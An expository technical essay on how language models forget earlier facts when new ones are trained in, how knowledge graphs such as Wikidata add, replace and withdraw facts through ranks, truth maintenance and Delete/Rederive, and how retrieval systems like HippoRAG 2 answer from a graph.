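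In 2021, Jang and colleagues had already named repeated exposure to the same data as a critical cause of forgetting. They had continued the training of T5, a Google model with 737 million weights, on about 168 million tokens of recent news. In most of their experiments, the best methods froze the original weights and trained added ones, as LoRA does. O'Neill and colleagues also used LoRA, but merged each addition into the model before training the next fact, and the 1% result shows that LoRA gives little protection when used that way. Larger batches don't avoid the problem either. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) describes a method that trained four sets of 500 facts into one model in sequence. After training on the other three sets, the model kept 31% of its recall of the first.

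If forgetting comes from overlap between updates, reducing that overlap might prevent it. O'Neill and colleagues tried this with O-LoRA, which gives each fact its own low-rank update and penalizes overlap between its input directions and those of earlier updates. On a scale from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (identical), the penalty reduced the average overlap from 0.0076 to 0.0029. Strict accuracy on application and composition questions about earlier facts was 46.7% with the penalty and 44.4% without it, but with only three runs, this difference is too small to establish a benefit.

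The updates had little overlap to remove. Vectors in the smaller Qwen3 model have 2,560 entries, and two random sets of 16 directions among them overlap by 16/2,560 on average, or about 0.006. Making updates perpendicular also doesn't guarantee that facts stay separate. An old question produces a vector with parts along many directions, and a new update can change the answer if it responds to any of them.

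Even varied training damaged more than the model's recall of earlier facts. On 100 unrelated questions covering mathematics, general knowledge and following a required format, average accuracy fell from 81.0% to 62.3% over the twenty facts. The model also became worse at using information in its prompt. Given a new invented fact and questions that required applying it or combining it with others, it scored 83.3% before the series and 73.9% after. Frequent retraining can therefore weaken the skill that a model needs to use an external store. But most of that skill survived. With the twenty trained facts back in the prompt, the model correctly answered 77.4% of the application and composition questions about them.

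### Erased or out of reach

A model that fails every question about a fact may still contain traces of it. Over three runs, O'Neill and colleagues found 54 cases of such complete failure after repeated training and only three after varied training. In each case, they measured the log-probability of a sentence stating the fact. For the 54 cases, the median share of the initial gain in log-probability that remained at the end of the series was 69%. For example, if the log-probability rose from −30 to −10 when the fact was trained in, then fell to −16.2 by the end, the fact would have kept 13.8 of the 20 points gained, or 69%.

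Of the models' 327 wrong answers about these facts, 225 (68.8%) contained content from a fact trained in later. The newer answers had apparently become more probable than the older ones in the softmax.

This is indirect evidence, as the researchers acknowledge. They measured the likelihood of one sentence per fact, and a sentence can remain likely even when the model can't answer questions from it. They didn't show that the forgotten facts could be recovered, and they didn't identify what blocked access to them.

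Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, recovered facts that a model seemed to have forgotten. They trained the model from scratch on 100,000 invented people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. The researchers then briefly retrained the model on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. Accuracy rose to 96%, even when they did this at the end of training on the new people. The retraining questions did not contain the tested answers, so the weights must still have held them. Wang and colleagues' biography experiment had a similar design, and much of the forgetting there may also have been recoverable.

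Zheng and colleagues think the early steps of new training break the connection between a type of question and the stored facts. Freezing the model's lowest layers during this training raised final accuracy on old questions from 11% to 44%, while the other methods they tried that did not use stored examples reached at most 22%.

Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan had proposed a similar account in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (2024). They argue that fine-tuning makes a model more likely to treat any prompt as an instance of the tasks it was recently trained on, and that a prompt that looks unlike the recent training data can bring back the older behaviour. In *Unveiling and Addressing Pseudo Forgetting in Large Language Models* (2024), Sun, Yang and colleagues give the example of a model that answered "Health and Wellness", a label from a different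 task, when it should have judged whether one sentence follows from another. For each failed example, they searched for a meaningless string of characters that would make the model answer correctly when added to the instruction, and found one more than 90% of the time. But the search aimed at the correct answer or the opening of a correct explanation, and several of the tasks have only two or three possible answers, so it might sometimes produce the right label from a model that had lost the ability. The result is also about tasks rather than single facts.

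Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed explanation so far in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*. They trained a small model on two groups of invented people, A and B. Each group's hometowns and other attributes came from its own lists. They then trained the model on new people whose attributes all came from B's lists. Accuracy on group A collapsed before the model had learned the new facts, partly recovered while it was learning them, and later declined slowly. The new training never included group A, so the facts that came back must have stayed in the weights.

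Questions about hometowns share most of their wording, so the first training steps move the internal vectors for all of them in the same direction, towards the cities on B's list. For example, a question about someone in group A might give Boston a score of 5, Denver 3 and Oslo 2, with only Oslo on B's list. If the shift adds 4 to the score of every city on that list, Oslo comes first with 6. Boston still scores higher than Denver, and subtracting the shift makes Boston the answer again.

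The recovery depends on normalization, which rescales each vector to a standard length. After rescaling, a large common shift shrinks the part of the vector that distinguishes one person from another. Once the model has learned that part for the new people, the shift interferes with their answers too, so training reduces it. Meanwhile, changes specific to individual facts build up and cause the slow final decline.

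To test this in a model trained on real text, Palit and colleagues removed the strongest single direction from each weight update in OLMo 2 1B, an open model with about a billion weights. This restored most of the lost facts, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. Training alone restored old facts only when the new ones were arbitrary. It did not restore them when the model learned who makes certain real products. A car's name suggests that the answer is a carmaker, so the common shift still helped with the new answers and training did not undo it.

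Repeated training on a single sentence could be an extreme case of such a shift, because every update pushes the model towards one answer. That would fit both the retained log-probability and the wrong answers taken from later facts, but Palit and colleagues did not study facts trained in one at a time.

Each of these repairs needs something an ordinary user lacks: old questions with their answers (Zheng and colleagues), the correct answer or explanation (Sun and colleagues), or a copy of the weights from before the training (Palit and colleagues).

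### Unfamiliar facts and familiar names

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, found that fine-tuning a language model on unfamiliar facts can make it worse at recalling facts it already knew. They sorted questions by how reliably PaLM 2-S, a Google model, could already answer them, and fine-tuned the model on different mixtures. It learned unfamiliar facts much more slowly than familiar ones. Accuracy on other questions was highest after five to ten passes through the data, when the model had learned few of the unfamiliar facts and training on them had done little harm. After 50 passes, it had learned them all. By then, a model trained only on unfamiliar facts correctly answered 55.8% of the test questions that the original model had reliably got right, compared with 98.4% for a model trained only on facts the original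 model reliably knew.

They suggested stopping early or removing unfamiliar facts from the training data. Neither helps when the model has to learn those facts. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the experiment with open models and found that the damage depends heavily on the names in the new facts. They taught Qwen 2.5 1.5B the countries of invented places, some with names assembled from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others with random codes for names. After a million new facts, accuracy on known facts had fallen by 39 points with the realistic names. With the codes, it fell by no more than 4 points at any scale. The model learned all the new facts in both cases, so a lack of capacity can't explain the difference.

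They also made names that were part word and part code. With 10,000 new facts, the more closely the model's internal vectors for the invented places resembled those for real cities, the more it forgot:

| Average similarity to real cities | Loss on known facts |
|---|---|
| 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The error-times-overlap rule from the two-weight memory also applies here, in a real language model. Unfortunately, most news is about people and places with ordinary names.

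Kaplan and colleagues greatly reduced forgetting by changing the training objective. They first trained the model for one pass on familiar questions and froze a copy. They then trained the model on 8,000 unfamiliar facts, with a penalty for output probabilities that differed from the copy's. Accuracy on known facts fell by about 2 points from its peak, compared with 15 in ordinary fine-tuning, and the model learned almost as many new facts as it did with ordinary fine-tuning. Final accuracy on known facts was 91%, compared with between 78% and 84% for LoRA and for penalties on weight changes, such as elastic weight consolidation. The new facts in these tests added to what the model knew and did not replace any of it. If a new fact were that Tom Beck had replaced Ana Ruiz, the frozen copy would still give Ruiz the higher probability, and the penalty would push the model back towards the outdated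 answer.

### How far the answers move

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, had already found that changes in a model's outputs predict forgetting better than changes in its weights. Their measure is the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible answer before and after training:

KL = Σ p_old × ln(p_old / p_new).

The researchers sum over the possible answers and average the result over questions from the new task, so they don't need any of the old training data.

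They tested KL divergence on a small network that had learned to recognize both digits and items of clothing. They then trained it on the digits alone, counting any digit of the right parity as correct, so "2" was a correct answer to a picture of a 4. Suppose the network starts by giving that picture a 60% chance of being labeled "4", 10% "2" and 30% "3". One course of training might change these to 85%, 14% and 1%, and a different course might change them to 1%, 98% and 1%. Both versions are right 99% of the time, but the KL divergence from the starting probabilities is 0.78 for the first and 3.25 for the second. Across many training runs, a curve based on KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing, while curves based on the size of the weight changes accounted for 34% to 58%. In language models trained on mathematics, chemistry and the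 use of software tools, KL divergence accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting.

This helps explain why reinforcement learning forgot less than ordinary fine-tuning in these experiments. Reinforcement learning samples answers from the model and makes the successful ones more likely, which tends to produce something like the 85% and 14% above. Ordinary fine-tuning pushes the model towards whatever answers it is given, even if they are all "2". When the researchers supplied the correct labels with the smallest possible KL divergence, ordinary fine-tuning forgot even less than reinforcement learning.

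In the twenty-fact experiment, O'Neill and colleagues did not control the size of their updates, and 24 steps on one repeated sentence changed the weights more in total than 24 steps on varied examples. Varied training may therefore have preserved earlier facts partly because it changed the weights less.

KL divergence does not reliably predict forgetting in every setting. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports that larger divergence went with more forgetting on one set of new material but often with less on another, though each comparison had only six data points. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that staying close to the old model on the current task protects earlier tasks only if the new data resemble the old. The language-model experiments in *RL's Razor* measured forgetting with general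 benchmarks, which would not detect the loss of a single fact, such as the name of a city's mayor.

Another problem with using reinforcement learning to teach new facts is that it can reward only answers the model produces. A model that has never read about Eastmere's election will almost never answer "Tom Beck", so there is rarely a correct answer to reward.

### Training a model on its own informed answers

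Self-distillation avoids this problem by putting the new information in a prompt during training. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026), one copy of the model, the student, writes an answer without the new information. A second copy, the teacher, has the source text and a worked answer in its prompt. At each position in the student's answer, the teacher assigns a probability to every possible token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's, so they follow the student's slowly.

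The researchers tested this on Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, which were not in Qwen2.5-7B's original training data. Direct questions were about details in the articles, and an answer counted as correct only if every detail was right. Indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, depended on the new facts without mentioning them.

| Method | Direct questions | Indirect questions |
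|---|---|---|
| Further training on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| Fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| No training, correct article in the prompt | 91% | 100% |

Without the article, the self-distilled model did almost as well as the model that could read it. The researchers measured forgetting in separate experiments on skills. Training on chemistry questions lowered the average score on six general benchmarks from 65.5 to 64.5 with self-distillation and to 53.4 with ordinary fine-tuning. When they trained one model on three skills in turn, it kept the earlier skills with self-distillation, but with ordinary fine-tuning it started to lose each skill as soon as training on the next began.

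Self-distillation needs about 2.5 times as much computation as fine-tuning and takes about four times as long. Its success depends on how well the model uses its prompt. On the chemistry questions, a model with three billion weights did worse with self-distillation than with fine-tuning, while a model with seven billion did four points better and one with fourteen billion did seven points better.

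The evidence so far is less favourable for facts trained in one at a time. O'Neill and colleagues tried a similar method on their twenty facts, again with the student writing the answers. Accuracy on earlier facts was 27% or 31%, depending on which direction of the KL divergence they used. That was better than the 13% they got when the teacher wrote the answers, but worse than the 46% from ordinary fine-tuning on varied examples. Their model had only four billion weights, and their teacher received the fact without a worked answer. In the disaster experiment, leaving out the worked answer cut accuracy on direct questions from 89% to 75%. That experiment trained in all its facts together, so it did not test whether the model would keep each fact after learning the next.

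## Adding, replacing and withdrawing facts in a knowledge graph

The case for a separate store depends on being able to add or remove one statement without changing the others. For the stored triples this is possible almost by definition, because a knowledge graph is a set of triples, and adding or removing one member of a set leaves the rest the same. But the change can affect conclusions that people and programs have drawn from the triples. Deleting one triple can leave several conclusions without support, and a database that has saved those conclusions will keep returning them.

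### Why a new triple leaves the old ones alone

A database finds triples with indexes, which work like the index of a book. One index might list triples by subject and relation, so that a search for "Eastmere" and "mayor" leads directly to the right entry. To add a triple, the database stores it and adds a line to each index. It may have to move other entries to make room, but it doesn't change their content. In the two-weight memory, by contrast, learning about Westmere changed the same numbers that produced the answer for Eastmere.

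Lookup of this kind requires a separate key for every person and place, and names make poor keys because different people can share one. Suppose the graph already contains a footballer called Tom Beck, who plays for Norland Rovers. If an editor enters Eastmere's new mayor under the same name, a query for the mayor's football club returns Norland Rovers, even though all the old triples are intact. Wikidata, a public knowledge graph that volunteers edit, avoids this by giving each entity and relation its own number. The actor George C. Scott is Q182450, the actress Colleen Dewhurst is Q253916, and the relation "spouse" is P26. These numbers work like perpendicular keys, since a search for one never matches another, but someone still has to pick the right number for each new fact.

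### Replacing a mayor

Editors can attach dates to a triple. Wikidata's entry for the marriage of Scott and Dewhurst has 1960 as its start, 1965 as its end and divorce as the cause of the ending. With dates of this kind, Eastmere's graph has one triple for the mayor before the election:

- (Eastmere, mayor, Ana Ruiz), start 1 May 2018

After the election it has two:

- (Eastmere, mayor, Ana Ruiz), start 1 May 2018, end 1 May 2026
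- (Eastmere, mayor, Tom Beck), start 1 May 2026

To find the mayor on a given date, a program looks for a triple that starts on or before that date and either has no end or ends after it. For 15 June 2024, only Ruiz's triple qualifies, because Beck's starts later. Only Beck's qualifies for today, and also for 1 May 2026 itself, because Ruiz's term doesn't end after that date. The editor had to end Ruiz's term as well as add Beck's triple, because otherwise Eastmere would have had two current mayors.

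Overwriting Ruiz's name with Beck's gives the right answer for today, but it loses the history. If the old start date stays in place, the graph will also wrongly show Beck as mayor since 2018.

Some entries were never true, and an end date would be wrong for those. Wikidata ranks statements as preferred, normal or deprecated (*Help:Ranking*). Under its guidelines, editors should add an end date to a value that has merely gone out of date, such as an old census figure or a post that someone lost at an election, rather than deprecate it. The accepted reasons for deprecating include "person found to be alive", for a date of death, and "election result invalidated". So if Ruiz loses an election, her triple keeps its normal rank and gets an end date, but if a court annuls her victory, editors deprecate the triple.

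A deprecated triple stays visible along with the reason for its rank, so an editor who later finds the same mistake in the same source can see that somebody has already rejected it. Deleting the triple would remove that warning. But a user of Wikimedia Phabricator, where Wikidata's developers discuss bugs and requests, complained that many editors would rather delete deprecated statements because readers barely noticed the marking. The same user reported that the number of statements with a preferred or deprecated rank had grown from about 720,000 in June 2019 to about 15 million a year later.

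Ranks also affect queries. Wikidata's usual search uses the best-ranked statements, which another Wikimedia Phabricator discussion defines as the preferred ones, or the normal ones if none are preferred. If a town has three population figures of normal rank and an editor adds a fourth as preferred, a query that used to return three figures now returns only the fourth, even though the other three haven't changed. Editors therefore often have to adjust an old statement when they add a new one. One editor wrote on Wikimedia Phabricator that they had added the new mayor of Washington, D.C., with preferred rank and set the previous mayor back to normal.

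### One mayor, several children

Barack Obama has two children in Wikidata, and both entries are correct. An editor can likewise add (Tom Beck, child, Mia) to a graph that already has (Tom Beck, child, Leo). The triples (Eastmere, mayor, Ana Ruiz) and (Eastmere, mayor, Tom Beck) have the same form as the child triples, but they can't both be true if neither has an end date. Because the triples don't show this difference, the database needs a separate rule that a town has at most one mayor at a time. It can then reject the second triple or prompt the editor to add an end date to the first.

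A rule without such a check can introduce new errors. In OWL, the standard language for rules of this kind on the web, two names may refer to the same thing unless someone has entered that they are different. Given the one-mayor rule and both triples, a reasoning program infers that Ana Ruiz and Tom Beck are the same person, and therefore that this person belongs to both the Greens and the Liberals.

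Wikidata lets editors enter contradictory values side by side, provided each has a source. This works because each entry records what a source contains, and sources can differ. If the community agrees on one value, editors can give it the preferred rank. A program that needs a single value, such as the name of a city's mayor, must still choose between the entries.

### Conclusions that outlive their premises

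Now add three rules to Eastmere's graph:

1. If the mayor is married, the mayor's husband or wife is the town's "mayor's spouse".
2. The mayor's spouse is a guest at the town's annual reception.
3. Every town councillor is a guest at the reception.

Ana Ruiz is married to Ben Cole, who also sits on the council. The first rule makes Cole the mayor's spouse, and the other two each make him a guest.

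A database can apply the rules whenever someone asks a question, or it can apply them in advance and save every conclusion as a further triple. Applying them in advance makes answering faster, and *Optimised Maintenance of Datalog Materialisations* (Hu, Motik and Horrocks, 2017) describes it as the usual choice when speed is critical. But if an editor deletes (Eastmere, mayor, Ana Ruiz), the saved conclusion (Eastmere, mayor's spouse, Ben Cole) remains, because deleting one triple leaves the others unchanged.

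Conclusions drawn from a fact need end dates too, so using end dates doesn't avoid this. If Ruiz was mayor from 2018 to 2026 and married Cole in 2020, Cole was the mayor's spouse from 2020 to 2026. When Ruiz's term ends, the derived triple about Cole must end on the same day, and if her term is deleted as a mistake, that triple must be deleted too.

One remedy is to record the reasons for each conclusion. *Truth Maintenance Systems For Problem Solving* (Doyle, 1977) describes a program that attaches justifications to facts and uses them to work out which beliefs still have support after a change. Almeida and Casals (2026) explain in *From Doyle to AGM* that in Doyle's fuller 1979 version, every belief is either IN or OUT. A conclusion is IN if all the facts in at least one of its justifications are IN.

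When the entry for Mayor Ruiz goes OUT, the program uses the records to find the triples that depend on it. The triple that records Cole as the mayor's spouse has a single justification, which includes Ruiz's term, so it goes OUT too. Cole's place at the reception has two justifications. One depends on his being the mayor's spouse and has failed, but the other depends on his council seat and still holds, so he remains a guest.

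If two beliefs conflict, the program can also use the records to trace their justifications back to the underlying assumptions and reconsider only those. Earlier programs often undid their most recent assumption first, even if it was unrelated to the conflict.

Keeping complete records can take a lot of memory. A later design, the assumption-based truth maintenance system, stores every minimal set of premises that supports a conclusion, which makes it quick to check what would hold under different assumptions. But if a conclusion has 20 parts and each part has two independent supports, there are 2^20 such sets, or more than a million. *Truth Maintenance* (McAllester, 1990) compares this design with a simpler one that stores one justification per conclusion and recomputes what has changed. The simpler design never needs more time or memory than a fixed multiple of the size of its rules, while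 the assumption-based one can need exponentially more. The assumption-based design can still be faster when there are few sets.

### Delete and rederive

Many databases use a method that needs no stored justifications, called Delete/Rederive. Suppose Tom Beck, who is married to Cara Beck, replaces Ruiz in a graph that records only current mayors. The method has three steps:

1. **Overdelete.** Remove Ruiz's triple and everything that depends on it, directly or through other conclusions, even if it might have other support.
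2. **Rederive.** For each conclusion removed, check whether any rule still produces it from the triples that remain. If so, put it back.
3. **Insert.** Add the new triples and everything that follows from them.

| Triple about Eastmere | Before | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayor: Ana Ruiz | Yes | No | No | No |
| Mayor's spouse: Ben Cole | Yes | No | No | No |
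| Reception guest: Ben Cole | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Mayor: Tom Beck | No | No | No | Yes |
| Mayor's spouse: Cara Beck | No | No | No | Yes |
| Reception guest: Cara Beck | No | No | No | Yes |

The Backward/Forward algorithm avoids the wasted work of removing Cole from the guest list and putting him back, because it looks for other support before deleting a conclusion. *ZodiacEdge* (2023) notes that the algorithm is available in the RDFox database. Another method, Counting, stores the number of ways the rules produce each conclusion. Cole's place at the reception starts with a count of two, which falls to one when Ruiz leaves office. The count for his triple as the mayor's spouse falls from one to zero, so the program deletes that triple.

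Counting fails when conclusions support each other in a circle. Say an editor enters that Eastmere is twinned with Lyden, and a rule makes twinning mutual. The program derives that Lyden is twinned with Eastmere, then uses this to derive the original statement again. The original now has a count of two, one for the entry and one for the rule. When the editor deletes the entry, the count falls only to one, so both statements stay in the database, supported only by each other. Delete/Rederive avoids this by removing both statements before it looks for support among the rest. Truth maintenance systems avoid it by disallowing circular justifications.

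Even with a correct method, deletion can take far longer than addition. In an example adapted from Hu and colleagues, Bea sits on 1,000 committees, each with one other member, and a rule makes members of the same committee colleagues. Working out everybody's colleagues at the start takes a few thousand steps. If the other 1,000 people all resign, Delete/Rederive has to check whether each of them still shares a committee with Bea. Each check may run through all 1,000 of her committees, for a total of up to a million steps. Hu and colleagues combined counting with Delete/Rederive and with Backward/Forward. Their version of Delete/Rederive keeps separate counts for rules that can form circles and rules that can't, while their version of Backward/Forward keeps counts only for rules that can't. The combinations were usually much faster than the originals, sometimes by orders of magnitude. *A Differential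 Datalog Interpreter* (2023) describes an extreme case in which someone deletes all the entered facts. The result should be an empty database, but Delete/Rederive still works through the old conclusions one by one.

Adding a fact can also overturn a conclusion. Doyle's system let a belief depend on the absence of another, as modern rule languages do. Eastmere might have a rule that the deputy is acting mayor whenever the graph contains no mayor. If an editor then adds Tom Beck as mayor, the graph can no longer conclude that the deputy is acting mayor. Changing a rule can also overturn a conclusion, even when the entered triples stay the same. *ZodiacEdge* handles changes to rules as well as data, which most related systems don't.

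### Choosing what to give up

These algorithms start once someone has decided which entry to remove. The theory of belief change deals with that decision. Its standard form comes from Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985, and researchers call it AGM after their initials. It treats a person's beliefs as a set K that already includes everything that follows from them, and defines three operations:

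- **Expansion**, K + α, adds a belief α and all its consequences, even if the result is contradictory.
- **Contraction**, K − α, gives up enough beliefs that α no longer follows from the rest.
- **Revision**, K * α, adds α while keeping the beliefs consistent.

Revision combines the other two:

K * α = (K − not-α) + α.

The person first gives up whatever implies that α is false, then adds α.

For example, suppose someone believes that Ruiz is mayor, that a town has only one mayor and that Ruiz belongs to the Greens. They then learn that Beck is mayor. The first two beliefs together contradict this, so one of them has to go. To keep as much as possible, logic permits them to drop either the belief that Ruiz is mayor or the one-mayor rule, and keep the other two beliefs. A cautious person might keep only what these two options share, which is Ruiz's party, but this discards the rule as well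 as the outdated fact. AGM uses a selection function to pick the preferred options and keeps what they share. Most people would rank a general rule above a single fact about who holds office, so they would give up the belief that Ruiz is mayor.

The ranking isn't always so obvious. Almeida and Casals give the example of believing that John was born in Portugal, that Pedro was born in Massaguassú, and that they are compatriots, then learning that Massaguassú is in Brazil. Any of the three beliefs could be wrong, and nothing in the statements indicates which. They note that AGM gives little guidance on where the ranking should come from. A database might rank facts by the reliability of their sources, if it has recorded those sources.

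AGM's belief sets are also impractical for a computer, because a set that contains all its own consequences is infinite and doesn't distinguish the statements somebody entered from those that follow from them. Later work therefore uses belief bases, which are finite lists of the entered statements. The triples that editors have entered in a knowledge graph form such a base.

How finely the information in a base is divided affects what remains when a fact is withdrawn. Nebel, Wölfl and Hué ask their students to compare a base containing *a* and *b* as separate statements with one containing the single statement "*a* and *b*". Both have the same consequences. But if *a* turns out to be false, the first base still has *b*, while the second loses both unless someone rewrites the statement. The sentence "Green politician Ana Ruiz is mayor of Eastmere" also combines two facts. Storing them as two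 triples, one for her party and one for her office, lets an editor withdraw the office and keep the party.

Bases also avoid Recovery, one of AGM's more doubtful requirements. Under Recovery, giving up a belief and then accepting it again should restore all the original beliefs. Suppose a website reports that Tom Beck has a daughter, from which it follows that he has a child. The website proves worthless, so a reader gives up the belief that he has a child, and with it the belief that he has a daughter. Later, a reliable newspaper reports that he has a child. Recovery would also restore the belief that he has a daughter, although the only evidence for that came from the website. A graph that has deleted the triple about the daughter doesn't restore it when the fact that he has a child is added.

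AGM also requires that new information be accepted over any existing beliefs that contradict it. This is reasonable for an official election result but a poor rule for text that a program has found on the web. Researchers have developed versions of revision that can accept only part of a new statement or reject it, depending on its credibility.

### When the world has changed

AGM describes learning more about a world that stays the same. Katsuno and Mendelzon argue that its requirements must be changed drastically before they can describe an update, in which the world has changed. An example shows why. A clerk knows that exactly one of Ruiz and Beck sits on the regional board, but not which. If the clerk then finds Beck's name in the board's current minutes, it follows that Ruiz isn't a member. But if Beck has just won an additional seat at a by-election, the clerk can't tell whether Ruiz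 is a member, because she may already have been on the board when Beck joined.

In AGM, new information that is consistent with the old beliefs is added to them. "Beck is on the board" is consistent with "exactly one of them is", so AGM rules out Ruiz in both situations. An update instead takes each way the world might have been before the change and alters it separately. If Ruiz was on the board, Beck has joined her. If Beck was already on it, nothing has changed. The clerk can therefore conclude only that Beck is a member. *A knowledge based framework for belief change part II* (1994) finds that updating relies on several strong assumptions that may limit its use in artificial intelligence.

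A plain triple can't express "exactly one of them", so an editor rarely meets the problem in this form. The distinction still matters when the editor decides what to do with an old triple. The editor adds an end date if the fact has stopped being true, and deprecates the triple if it is now thought to have been wrong from the start. No algorithm can decide which to do from the triples (Eastmere, mayor, Ana Ruiz) and (Eastmere, mayor, Tom Beck) alone, because the same pair could result from an election or from a mistake.

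### A graph that grew and got worse

In the examples so far, a careful editor enters each fact. The Never-Ending Language Learner (NELL) was an attempt to add facts without an editor. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University started the program in January 2010 and had it read web pages continuously. They gave it 123 categories, such as cities and birds, and 55 relations, such as which team an athlete plays for, each with 10 to 15 examples. From these examples, NELL learned phrases and page layouts that signal a category or relation. It used those patterns to find new facts, and used the new facts to learn more phrases. *Machine Knowledge* (2020) calls this feedback loop the central element of the design.

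After 67 days, NELL had accepted 242,453 beliefs, about 95% of them simple category memberships. Its developers checked a random sample of 100 from each third of the run:

| Round of learning | Beliefs accepted | Correct in sample |
|---|---|---|
| 1–22 | 88,502 | 90% |
| 23–44 | 77,835 | 71% |
| 45–66 | 76,116 | 57% |

Estimates from samples of this size could be off by up to about ten points, much less than the fall from 90% to 57%. Overall, roughly 64,000 of the beliefs were wrong. The number would be higher for a graph meant to be current, because the judges counted as correct any facts that had once been true, such as a team's former coach.

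Adding a false triple didn't damage a true one, so this was not the kind of interference that occurs in a network. The decline came partly from NELL finding the easy facts first, and partly from mistakes that led to further mistakes. For example, NELL had correctly classified cookies as baked goods. From web pages about browser settings, it learned that the phrase "are enabled in" often follows the names of baked goods, and so it found "persistent cookies". A second part of the program, which classified names by their form, also classified this as a baked good because it ended in "cookies", and NELL accepted it. This early version never withdrew a triple it had accepted.

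Later versions of NELL could remove beliefs it had lost confidence in, and people corrected it more often. *NELL2RDF* (2018) lists a component that applied their corrections to the graph. People gave NELL 85,088 notes over its first 802 rounds of learning, nearly all to point out false beliefs. NELL had more than 80 million beliefs when its developers wrote *Never-Ending Learning*, and about 117 million in July 2017. It held only 3.81 million of those, or about 3%, with high confidence. Tests on its most confident new findings showed that its reading had improved over the years. Accuracy still varied by subject, with more than 95% of its top findings correct for rivers and fewer than half correct for the capitals of countries.

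NELL caught errors using rules similar to the one-mayor rule, such as the rule that nothing is both a beverage and a city. Its developers admitted that such checks can only test whether beliefs are consistent with one another, and false beliefs can be consistent too. Another safeguard is to store a probability with each fact. According to *Uncertainty Management in the Construction of Knowledge Graphs* (2024), Knowledge Vault estimated these probabilities from what programs had found on the web and from the contents of existing knowledge graphs. Having more sources raised a fact's probability, though many websites can copy the same mistake.

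### Duplicates and gaps

Because triples are independent, a correction can also fail to reach everywhere it should. Suppose the graph has separate entries for "Eastmere" and "City of Eastmere", both with Ruiz as mayor. After the election, an editor updates the first, but the second still returns Ruiz. In a neural network, the two names would probably have similar vectors, and part of the correction would carry over. Keeping triples independent prevents interference but also prevents this kind of generalization, so somebody has to find the duplicates and merge them.

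NELL learned to recognise when two names, such as "NYC" and "New York City", refer to the same thing, using their spelling and the facts it had stored about each. Two city names with the same mayor probably refer to one city, but two in the same country may well refer to different cities. Evidence from mayors is weakest just after an election, when one entry has the new mayor and the other still has the old one. Merging entries too readily causes the opposite error, and would record Tom Beck the footballer as a mayor.

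A missing fact is ambiguous. If the graph has no spouse for Tom Beck, he might be single, or nobody might have entered his marriage. Wikidata lets editors record "no value" when there is no spouse and "unknown value" when there is one but nobody has established who it is. An absent triple means neither. Deleting "Ruiz is mayor" therefore withdraws the claim without asserting that she isn't mayor, much as contraction differs from revision in AGM. Rules that treat absence as evidence that a fact is false ignore this difference. If Eastmere has a mayor whom no editor has entered, the rule about the deputy will wrongly put the deputy in charge.

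The second premise in the argument for a separate store holds only in a narrower form. The statements that editors enter are independent of each other, but the conclusions that follow from them are not. A database can keep its conclusions up to date only where its rules cover them and its entries refer to the right things. Deleting a triple won't withdraw a conclusion that a language model has already drawn from it and written into a report or an email.

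## Language models that answer from an external graph

The argument for a separate store also assumes that everything a system must keep current can be written as individual statements, and that a language model answers from the statements it receives. Both assumptions hold well enough on fixed collections of text for retrieval to raise accuracy a great deal, but they hold less well when facts change.

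### From a document to an answer

HippoRAG 2, the retrieval system by Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, builds its graph from ordinary text. A language model reads each passage and writes triples, without a fixed list of relations. A smaller model called an encoder turns each name into a vector, and the program links names whose vectors are similar enough, such as "Eastmere" and "City of Eastmere". Each passage also becomes a node, linked to the names that occur in it.

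When a question arrives, the encoder compares it with the triples and picks the five closest. A language model discards any that look irrelevant, and the names in the others become starting points for a search of the graph. The search ranks the passages, and the language model answers from those at the top. Each step can introduce an error of its own:

| Step | Possible error |
|---|---|
| Turn text into triples | "Beck takes office if the recount confirms his win" becomes (Tom Beck, mayor of, Eastmere), without the condition |
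| Match names | The program links Mayor Tom Beck to the footballer |
| Choose starting points | The filter discards the triple about the mayor |
| Search the graph | Passages about Eastmere's river rank above the one about Beck's party |
| Answer | The model receives "Tom Beck" but answers "Ana Ruiz" from its weights |

For a collection of 11,656 passages, the language model extracted about 141,000 links between names, and the rule that matches similar names added another 1.13 million. Four fifths of the links in that graph are guesses that two names mean the same thing. A wrong guess leaves every triple intact, but it can lead a search from Eastmere to Westmere. This happens for the same reason as in a neural network, because different things have similar vectors.

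### Ranking passages with Personalized PageRank

The search uses Personalized PageRank, a variant of the method that Google first used to rank web pages. It imagines a walker who moves through the graph at random. At each step, the walker either follows a link or jumps back to a starting point, and a node's score is the share of time the walker spends there. HippoRAG 2 gives the two options equal probability, so

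score of a node = ½ × its share of the starting weight + ½ × the sum, over its neighbours, of (neighbour's score ÷ neighbour's number of links).

Suppose someone asks which party Eastmere's mayor belongs to, and all the starting weight is on Eastmere. The graph links Eastmere to Tom Beck and Beck to the Liberals. An election report mentions Eastmere and Beck, and a party membership list mentions Beck and the Liberals. Solving the equations gives these scores:

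| Node | Score |
|---|---|
| Eastmere | 0.567 |
| Tom Beck | 0.200 |
| Election report | 0.167 |
| Liberals | 0.033 |
| Membership list | 0.033 |

The membership list gets a score even though it never mentions Eastmere, because the walker can reach it through Beck. A passage with no path to Eastmere would get zero. To avoid missing such passages, HippoRAG 2 also gives every passage a small starting weight proportional to its similarity to the question.

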